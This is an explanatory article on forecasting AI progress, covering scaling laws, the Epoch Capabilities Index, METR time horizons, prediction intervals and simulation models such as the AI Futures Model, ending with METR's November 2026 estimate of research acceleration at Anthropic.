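# Forecasting AI progress: one scaling trend, ranges or conditional scenarios

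## What is being forecast, and how a scaling law becomes a dated prediction

AI forecasting means estimating what AI systems will be able to do by a given time, or when they will reach a given ability. Its targets range from a score on a single test to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The wording of the target can change the forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour was 2116.

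Most quantitative forecasts extend a measured trend. The trend may relate a model's error to the resources used to train it, or a model's measured ability to its release date. Forecasters disagree about how far these trends can be extended and whether the result should be a single date, a range or a forecast conditional on stated assumptions.

### Loss, parameters and compute

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The loss would be about 0.69 if the model always assigned that token a probability of one half, and zero if it always assigned it a probability of one.

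Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to reduce the loss. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. A common approximation is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens therefore needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

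### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that connects these quantities to the loss. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, at sizes up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that with enough data and a well-chosen model size, loss fell with compute along a simple curve:

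$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

$C_0$ is a constant that depends on details such as the vocabulary. The relation held as compute varied by a factor of about a hundred million. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, but noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Because the exponent is small, reducing the loss substantially takes a large increase in compute. Doubling compute multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.05}$, or 0.966, a cut of about 3%. Halving the loss takes $2^{1/0.05} = 2^{20}$, or roughly a million, times as much compute.

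That figure applies to the whole loss, because the formula has no floor. Real text has one: even an ideal predictor could not know the next word for certain. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that separates the floor from the part that training can remove:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

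$E$ is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. The second term is the penalty for having only $N$ parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only $D$ tokens. $A$ and $B$ set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how quickly each shrinks. The fit gave $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$.

If a developer splits each compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, both penalties shrink in proportion to $C^{-ab/(a+b)}$, or about $C^{-0.15}$ with these values. Halving the reducible loss, meaning everything above $E$, then takes about 90 times as much compute. The earlier figure of a million times was for halving the total loss, which is impossible under this formula with any amount of compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is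 reducible. Half of that total is 0.97, well below the floor. Two formulas that both fit their data well can therefore give completely different predictions far beyond that data.

They also led to different advice. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2 each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and about a quarter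 of the training text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. The largest models used to fit the rule had about 16 billion parameters, so the result showed that the rule worked beyond the range of its data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, confirmed the practical rule of about 20 tokens per parameter but got different values for the formula behind it. They rebuilt much of the data from a published chart and fitted the same formula again, which gave a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. With those values, Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.16 instead of 0.25, and halving it takes about 50 times the compute instead of 90. The original fitting program had stopped too early, which also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. A scaling law's parameters are therefore uncertain, and that uncertainty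 matters more the further a forecaster extends the curve.

### From a formula to a date

None of these formulas contains a year, so a forecaster has to work from spending to a date through a series of steps. Sarma and colleagues call such forecasts compute-centric because they project from trends in processing power, hardware investment and the compute used in training.

| Link | What the forecaster needs to know | Does a scaling law supply it? |
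|---|---|---|
| Money and chips to compute | Future spending, chip prices and speeds, electricity, length of training runs | No |
| Compute to effective compute | How fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same result | No. A fit describes one way of training, and a better way needs a new fit |
| Effective compute to loss | The exponents and the floor | Yes, near the range of the fitted runs |
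| Loss to task performance | Which abilities appear at which loss | No. The connection is loose and varies by task |
| Task performance to date | The yearly growth of the inputs, and what counts as arrival | No |

Effective compute, in the second row, is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, adopting it triples a developer's effective compute.

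The same scaling law can give very different dates, depending on how fast training compute grows and algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold each year and that algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and it takes about 1.8 years to reach the 90-fold increase that halves the reducible loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' fit. If algorithmic progress stops, the same increase takes about 3.3 years. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate but compute only doubles each year, it takes about 2.5 years.

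The fourth link has become harder to model as training has changed. The Kaplan and Hoffmann formulas describe only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

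### Measuring ability directly

Many forecasters therefore skip most of the chain. They plot a measure of what models can do against release date and extend the line. Most of these forecasts now use one of two measures.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one score per model. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score near zero and later ones score near the maximum. The index links benchmarks through models that have taken more than one, as an examiner could compare two exams if enough students had sat both.

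The underlying formula comes from educational testing. If $M$ is a model's capability, $Q$ a benchmark's difficulty and $s$ the benchmark's slope, then

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(M - Q)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but going from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more index points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08. A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and calculates a 90% interval for each model's score. It then rescales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150.

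The program receives no release dates or compute figures, so a steady rise in scores over time is a finding rather than an assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, fitted 179 models on an earlier version of the scale and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend gave a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, up from about 2.65 for GPT-5.

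The ECI's ranking of models is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares ECI points to IQ points, whose spacing also depends on modelling assumptions. The step from 115 to 130 IQ points need not be the same amount of ability as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on the index is therefore good evidence of continuing improvement on benchmarks, but weaker evidence that ability in some deeper sense grows by equal amounts each year.

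#### The time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more tangible unit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has a 50% chance, according to the fitted curve, of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

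As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the measurement begins with people. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. In the notation of METR (2026), slightly simplified, the chance of success on a task of human length $t$ is

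$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $k$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If $k$ is 1, the formula reduces to $h/(h+t)$. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on half-hour tasks 80% of the time, so its 80% time horizon would be 30 minutes. METR publishes both figures.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long people take to do a task, not how long the model works. METR finds that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the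 project, who need longer than a colleague who already knows the code.

As models have improved, the task set has become less able to measure them. METR (2026) revised it in January, raising the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By May it was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. The latest revision came out in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America describes the additions as much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

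Two independent checks affect how the trend should be read. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of errors in the human times. The doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. With the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America reports, an error of that size would move the date at which models cross a given horizon by about five months, which is tolerable for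 a forecast several years out but serious for one about next spring. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

### Four kinds of statement

Forecasters can report the same trend in different forms. The examples below are invented forecasts of the 50% time horizon of the best public model at the end of 2028.

- **Point forecast**, a single predicted value or date: "The horizon will be 1,000 hours."
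- **Prediction interval**, a range with a stated probability of containing the outcome: "There is an 80% chance that the horizon will lie between 200 and 5,000 hours."
- **Conditional forecast**, a probability or range that assumes some other event: "If training compute stops growing in 2027, there is a 70% chance that the horizon will stay below 500 hours."
- **Scenario**, a consistent description of one possible future, with or without a probability: "A shortage of chips halts the growth of training runs in 2027. Developers turn to better algorithms, and the horizon stalls for a year before rising again."

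Ho and colleagues, for example, converted their extrapolation for October 2028 into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

Conditional forecasts can also feed back into an ordinary one. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first puts the probability of some event $U$ at 10%. The expert then considers a related event $O$, and estimates how likely $O$ is and how likely $U$ would be with and without it. The pieces combine as

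$$P(U) = P(O)\,P(U \mid O) + P(\text{not } O)\,P(U \mid \text{not } O)$$

where the vertical bar means "given". The expert's new figure comes out at 13%. The change is small, but now a critic can see which of the three estimates to dispute.

An extrapolated trend also depends on a condition of this kind, even if it is unstated. Extending the ECI line to 2028 means assuming that spending, chip supply and algorithmic progress will keep raising the index at the pace of the fitted years, or that a faster rise in one will make up for a slowdown in another. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their projection doesn't account for what drives the trend. This omission can change the forecast substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that models will reach some threshold by 2028 if the inputs keep growing, but only 20% if they slow down. With a 40% chance of a slowdown, the overall probability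 is 50%.

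## The case for extrapolating one trend

Forecasters who extend a single trend generally accept that it could break. They hold that a line through past results is the right place to start, and that anyone who departs from it needs a specific reason. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a study that Google DeepMind commissioned, describes the procedure as measuring how fast something has grown recently, looking into the causes, and assuming the growth will continue unless there is an obvious obstacle.

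One argument for extrapolating a single trend is simplicity. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, its height and its slope. Past results fix both, which leaves little room for a forecaster's hopes or fears to affect the forecast. A model with separate terms for chips, spending and algorithms has many more numbers, and some of them are guesses. If six guesses are multiplied together and each is 20% too high, the result is about three times too high, although no single guess looks unreasonable. Fitting a line still takes some judgement, because the forecaster has to choose what to measure and when to start, and the starting date can change the forecast a lot.

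Trends that combine many sources of progress also reflect many past inventions. Training compute for the largest models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. During that time the field adopted the transformer and began training language models on huge bodies of text, yet someone who extended the 2020 trend could have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. Epoch AI argues that the most important inventions are general methods for using more compute, so they appear as a continuation of the trend. If so, a forecaster who adds extra growth for the next invention counts it twice, because the trend already reflects inventions arriving at the usual rate. The evidence is stronger for compute than for ability, since the compute data cover 15 years and the ECI series starts only in 2023.

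The third argument is that obstacles people warned about have often been overcome without slowing the trend. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the ECI began to rise faster in early 2024, just when people were saying that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, was reaching its limits. Epoch AI found that GPT-4.5, one of the models that prompted such claims, improved roughly as much as scaling predicted. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, where tenfold increases in compute had recently brought gains of about 14%.

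This argument is weaker than it sounds, because people remember the obstacles that were overcome and nobody keeps a full list of those that were predicted. The pessimists of 2024 may also have been partly right about pretraining, since much of the speed-up came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, while the best models without this training have gained 6.

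### Would a new paradigm continue the old trend?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten applies the same thinking to a change in the basic design of AI, the case where it seems least likely to work. He is replying to people who think that large language models can never become AGI and that AGI must therefore be far off.

In Alexander's account, new paradigms have been useful because they let scaling continue after an older approach stopped turning compute into results efficiently. Language models still turn compute into results, so laboratories have no need to gamble on a replacement. If that ends, Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try out the alternatives they already have lying around. Progress then picks up where language models stopped, and at the same rate. The current trend would be the best guide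 to the future even if language models never reach AGI. (Alexander also thinks the wait could be short, with a 25% chance of a suitable paradigm within three to five years.)

The claim that laboratories wait for the old approach to fail doesn't fit the most recent case very well. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, when ordinary language models were still improving. In Epoch AI's data, the record for models without reasoning training rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 134.3 in October and 137.6 the following February. Alexander could answer that adding reasoning training to language models was a small bet, and that replacing them would be a much bigger one. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten assumed that the companies were already working on every available approach, but agreed that most researchers would stay with scaling until it stalled. Another thought that a model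 able to keep learning after release made little commercial sense while companies were training a new one every couple of months. The claim is more plausible if it means that laboratories put most of their effort into the old approach, which leaves room to explore alternatives on the side. If they do switch early, the new method adds to gains the old one is still producing, and a forecast that extrapolates the old trend will be too low.

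The prediction that confusion would last only a few months has better support, at least for the period after somebody has found a method that works. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had reasoning models within six months of OpenAI's. As Epoch AI notes, many researchers had long predicted that models would need better ways of using compute while answering, and the method arrived once models were good enough for the training to work. Alexander adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went to scaling up, and that the computers now exist. But reasoning training started from finished language models. A paradigm that can't reuse them might need new software and new data, and it's possible that none of the existing ideas is the right one. At 14 points a year, a six-month pause would lower the forecast by 7 points. A three-year pause would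 lower it by 42, which is most of the distance between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the best model of November 2026.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that progress resumes at the same place and the same rate. On the day the first reasoning models came out, Epoch AI's trend line for them stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at about 132.6, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate. The new line then rose more than twice as fast. Extending the older line to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, but the actual record was 174. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern, a jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep, on three of the four measures it examined. Those three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning. The fourth, built from the machine-learning test WeirdML,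 showed no acceleration.

The faster rate may not last. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that laboratories are quickly scaling up expensive methods from a very low base, so the speed-up will fade as costs rise.

So far, the argument has led to underestimates of progress. This does little to weaken Alexander's reply to the sceptics, since a new paradigm that speeds up progress gives even less reason to relax. It is a bigger problem for anyone using the argument to defend a straight line, because the slope more than doubled with the one recent change large enough to test the argument.

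### How to extrapolate an index

The Rosetta Stone paper by Ho and colleagues gives the clearest worked example of extrapolating an index. The method has four steps.

1. **Estimate each model's ability from overlapping benchmarks.** Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. The scores alone don't settle the scale. If every capability and difficulty doubles and every slope halves, the predicted scores stay the same, and they also stay the same if every capability and difficulty rises by one unit. Ho and colleagues therefore gave one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and measured everything else against it.
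2. **Keep only the models that were the best yet when they came out.** Without this step, a burst of small, cheap models would look like a slowdown.
3. **Fit a straight line to those models by release date.** The slope was 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One year's progress is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.
4. **Extend the line.** Three more years add 1.65 units.

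The interval around the result is narrower than it looks. For the time horizon in October 2028 it ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the top is 11.5 times the bottom. In Ho and colleagues' conversion, each extra unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by $e^{3.69}$, or about 40. Over three years the difference between the highest and lowest slope comes to 0.66 units, and

$$e^{3.69 \times 0.66} \approx 11.4$$

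Uncertainty about the past slope is therefore enough to explain the whole interval. The interval doesn't seem to account for a change in the trend, or for the chance that the conversion fails at horizons far longer than any used to fit it.

Ho and colleagues call their forecast naive and note that a slowdown in compute growth, or AI systems that speed up research, could make it wrong. They also acknowledge that a single number can't show that a model is strong at coding but weak with images. The benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, many are unrealistic, and scores depend on how the tester sets up the model. When Ho and colleagues fitted the same kind of line to data from before September 2024, it came out slightly too low for the following year, which they attribute to reasoning models.

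They also looked for a change of slope and found one in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. On the present ECI scale, where GPT-5 is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, these rates are roughly 8 and 16 points a year, and the overall rate of 0.55 is about 13. But the search had a high false-alarm rate, detecting an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

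### A projection to the end of 2028

The latest ECI figures allow a similar forecast. Epoch AI fitted its line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. With $t$ as the number of years since GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, the line is approximately

$$\text{ECI} = 150.1 + 14.2\,t$$

For early November 2026 this gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174 for the next record model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, it scored 174, five points above the previous record. That is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the line. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI is speeding up AI research, but caution that the score is only one data point.

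A forecaster has to decide whether that point is ordinary scatter around the old line, a sign that the line is steeper than it seemed, or a jump to a new level from which progress continues at the old rate. The last row of the table below shows what happens if progress falls back to the pace of models without reasoning training.

| How the forecaster extends the trend | Points per year | ECI at the end of 2028 |
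|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's line, with data up to June 2026 | 14.2 | 198 |
| The same line, refitted with Fable 5.2 added | 15.6 | 203 |
| The old rate, counted from Fable 5.2's 174 | 14.2 | 204 |
| The rate before reasoning models, counted from 174 | 6.4 | 188 |

The refit is approximate because it leaves out the other records set since June. Even so, the first three rows lie within six points of each other, or about five months of progress. A forecast two years out therefore depends fairly little on how the newest model is treated and much more on whether the faster rate lasts, which makes a difference of 16 points if the starting point is 174.

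The index formula gives some idea of what a score of 198 would mean. Suppose Fable 5.2 gets half the marks on some benchmark. A model scoring 198, which is 24 points higher, should get about 87% if the benchmark has WeirdML's gentle slope, and over 99% if it has ARC-AGI's steep one. Most of today's tests would be too easy to measure such a model well, so Epoch AI would need harder ones to check the forecast.

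ECI scores themselves change a little. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Bogaart and colleagues give it 169. In November 2026 Epoch AI also changed its statistical method, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. A few days later, Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the estimates depend on how the program handles perfect scores. Under the index formula only an infinitely capable model would score exactly 100%, so the program has to replace such results with something slightly lower. Revisions of one to three points are small next to the 24-point rise in the forecast, but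 they're large enough to move a model from on trend to a couple of months ahead.

A high score also doesn't guarantee equally good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A forecast of 198 is therefore a forecast about benchmarks, and predicting jobs or AGI from it requires a further argument. Epoch AI itself thinks scaling trends can predict progress on tasks where AI is already improving, but can't date the arrival of general intelligence.

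### What the line leaves out

The main objection to extrapolating a trend is that the line doesn't show what causes the trend. On whether AI's growth will continue, a critic in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, writes, "The answer to that question is not in the chart." The critic remarks that extending the best years of a company like Tesla would have it taking over the whole world economy. Nobody expects that, because people understand what would stop it.

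Epoch AI's figures show the compute in the largest training runs growing four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of leading AI chips grows only 2.3-fold. Training runs can outpace the stock for a while because a single run uses only about 2.5% of it. At those rates, however, one run would need every leading AI chip in the world within five to seven years. Growth in training compute has to slow before then, and a straight line through ECI scores doesn't account for that slowdown.

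Ho and colleagues estimate that if compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still raise the trend line by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the current rate, but their range runs from 0.1 to 0.5. The best reply from defenders of the simple trend is that its slope is fairly well measured, with an uncertainty of only about a fifth, while a model of its causes relies on several poorly measured numbers. To separate the effects of compute and algorithms, Ho and colleagues needed families of models trained by the same recipe at different sizes, and they had enough data on only three, all from Meta's LLaMA series. Their central estimate is that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, but the range runs from no reduction at all to a factor of 50.

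The reply works as long as compute and algorithms keep growing together. If compute contributed less to past progress than Ho and colleagues think, algorithms must have contributed more, and the two errors cancel in the total. Once compute slows and algorithms don't, the errors no longer cancel, and the forecast depends on the split between the two contributions, which is hard to measure. Anyone who still uses the overall slope is assuming that the split doesn't matter.

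Some critics would at least build the eventual slowdown into the curve. Alexander takes on their slogan, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids (S-shaped curves that level off), in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, and concedes that it is technically true. A commenter in *All exponentials are eventually S-curves* argues that a curve with a bend is the better model, because we know the bend will come. The trouble is finding it. A standard S-curve with ceiling $L$, growth rate $k$ and midpoint $t_0$ is

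$$y = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}} \approx L\,e^{k(t - t_0)} \quad \text{well before } t_0$$

Doubling a logistic curve's ceiling and moving its midpoint later by $\ln 2 / k$ leaves the early part of the curve unchanged. For a measure that is still growing exponentially, as the time horizon has been, a curve that levels off soon at a low ceiling and one that levels off later at a high ceiling can therefore fit the data about equally well.

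Alexander instead proposes assuming that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long again as it already has, according to a summary on the website Random Chaos. Under this rule, a trend of age $T$ has a $t/(T+t)$ chance of stalling within the next $t$ years. Scaling had been delivering gains for about seven years by May 2026, so the chance of a stall was 2/9, or 22%, within two years and about 27% by the end of 2028. Someone who accepts the rule and also forecasts an ECI of 198 for that date should expect a roughly one-in-four chance that the trend will have stalled by then.

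## The case for forecasting a range

A forecast that gives an ECI of 198 at the end of 2028 and a one-in-four chance that progress stalls first already includes more than a single number. Forecasters who prefer ranges would publish the whole spread of outcomes, because anyone planning for AI has to prepare for results far from the middle of that spread. Farmer and Lafond (2015) argue in *How predictable is technological progress?* that a point forecast has limited value unless it is very accurate, and can be dangerous if people take it too seriously.

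A range can also mislead. If it is too narrow, it gives false confidence, and if it is too wide, it rules nothing out. The case for ranges therefore depends on forecasters being able to say how wide a range should be.

### Where the width comes from

Two parts of the width come straight from past data: noise, and uncertainty about the slope. Farmer and Lafond calculate both by treating a trend as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the last one ended. If the shocks have a standard deviation of $s$, and a forecaster estimates the drift from $m$ past steps, then the error of a forecast $t$ steps ahead has

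$$\text{variance} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term is the noise, since $t$ independent shocks each add $s^2$. The second comes from the slope, which is an average over $m$ steps and so has a variance of $s^2/m$. Applying it $t$ times multiplies that variance by $t^2$.

Suppose an index gains an average of 7 points every half-year, close to the ECI's recent pace, and is subject to shocks with a standard deviation of 3 points. With eight half-years of data, the standard deviation of the forecast error is 3.2 points after six months, 7.3 after two years and 12 after four. When the forecast period is as long as the data period, here four years, future shocks and error in the estimated slope contribute equally to the variance, and beyond that the slope error contributes more.

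Real errors are larger than this. The forecaster has to estimate $s$ from the same short record, which multiplies the expected squared error, measured against the estimated $s$, by $(m-1)/(m-3)$. Shocks also tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress makes another one more likely. Farmer and Lafond found this by hindcasting the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts from successive past years, up to 20 years ahead, each based on the five most recent yearly changes. Squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted until Farmer and Lafond allowed for the runs. For the invented index, the two corrections raise the two-year standard deviation from 7.3 points to about 11.

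The corrections matter most for unlikely outcomes. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, and Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. With the same inputs, the basic formula gives just over 1%.

The choice of technologies in the hindcast favored the method. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because the costs of those 13 showed no significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster working halfway through that record couldn't have known which ones to drop.

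They also found that forecasts got better with longer histories, up to 16 years, the longest that enough of the data allowed. Anyone who fits only the last year or two of AI progress because the pace has changed therefore needs a wider range. The random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average than a line fitted through all the points, especially at short horizons. That is some reason to project from Fable 5.2's score of 174 instead of expecting later models to fall back to the old trend line.

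For a quantity that grows exponentially, uncertainty about the slope alone can produce a huge spread. METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which put the pace in early 2026 at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The more recent figure is about four months. Starting from a horizon of 16 hours:

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years |
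|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 170 hours |
| 4 months | 128 hours | 1,020 hours |

Both forecasters expect the trend to continue, but one expects that in two years models will complete tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, and the other expects tasks that take six months.

Both rows also assume a fixed doubling time, which is a choice of curve. To look for an acceleration in AI capabilities, Epoch AI fitted seven curves to the same data: one straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, a line with at most one break, and four curves that could bend upward. An index at 174 that gains 14 points a year reaches 202 in two years. If its pace also rises steadily, by 4 points a year every year, it reaches 210. Epoch AI did not let those four curves bend downward, which makes sense in a search for acceleration, but a forecaster building a range would have to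 add some curves that level off.

Forecasts that model the causes of progress also have uncertain inputs. Multiplying six guesses that are each off by 20% produces a threefold error only if they all err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error shrinks to a factor of about 1.6. Errors in AI forecasts probably aren't independent, since a financial crisis would cut both spending and chip orders. If so, a simulation that draws each input separately will produce a range that is too narrow.

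The measure itself also has error, so the starting point of a forecast is uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google DeepMind model from November 2025, an ECI of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is about 7 points wide, or about half a year of progress.

### Running many futures

A simulation model combines these sources of uncertainty. The modeller writes down how the inputs lead to progress and gives each uncertain input a probability distribution instead of a single value. The computer draws one value for every input, calculates the resulting progress, and repeats this thousands of times. If a tenth of the simulated futures reach some milestone before 2028, the model's probability for it is 10%.

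An early example is Epoch AI's Direct Approach of 2023, which started from scaling laws for training loss. A model's reducible loss measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. At Chinchilla's 0.25 per token, the judge needs about 18 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, because $18 \times 0.25$ is roughly $\ln 100$. At 0.001 per token, the judge needs about 4,600. Epoch AI reasoned that a model able to pass as human over the length of a scientific paper could do the intellectual work of writing one, so the compute needed to train such a model is a rough upper bound on the compute needed to automate that work. It then used distributions for the length of text, the skill of human judges, future spending and algorithmic progress to get a range of dates. The method covered only models trained to predict text, which limits its use now that reinforcement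 learning matters so much.

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, is more ambitious. It centres on a simulated loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. AI systems gradually take over coding and get better at what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running. Faster coding lets a laboratory try more ideas, but experiments also need compute, so the model combines research labour with the compute available for experiments. Together, these improve the algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and growing training compute then produce a stronger AI, which speeds up research again.

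The strength of every link is uncertain. A shortage of compute for experiments cancels most of the benefit of faster coding in one simulated future and hardly matters in another. Members of the group also enter their own distributions, so they get different forecasts from the same equations. METR has published a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, based on this one but with only eight parameters. It partly answers the complaint that such models contain too many guesses. But a simpler model fixes assumptions that the larger one leaves open, so its range leaves out the uncertainty about them.

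The group's main target is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which an AI company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, used the model to estimate a 50% chance of reaching SAR before 2029.

### The test of November 2026

Less than three months later, on 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a measurement to compare with the simulated futures. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

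METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

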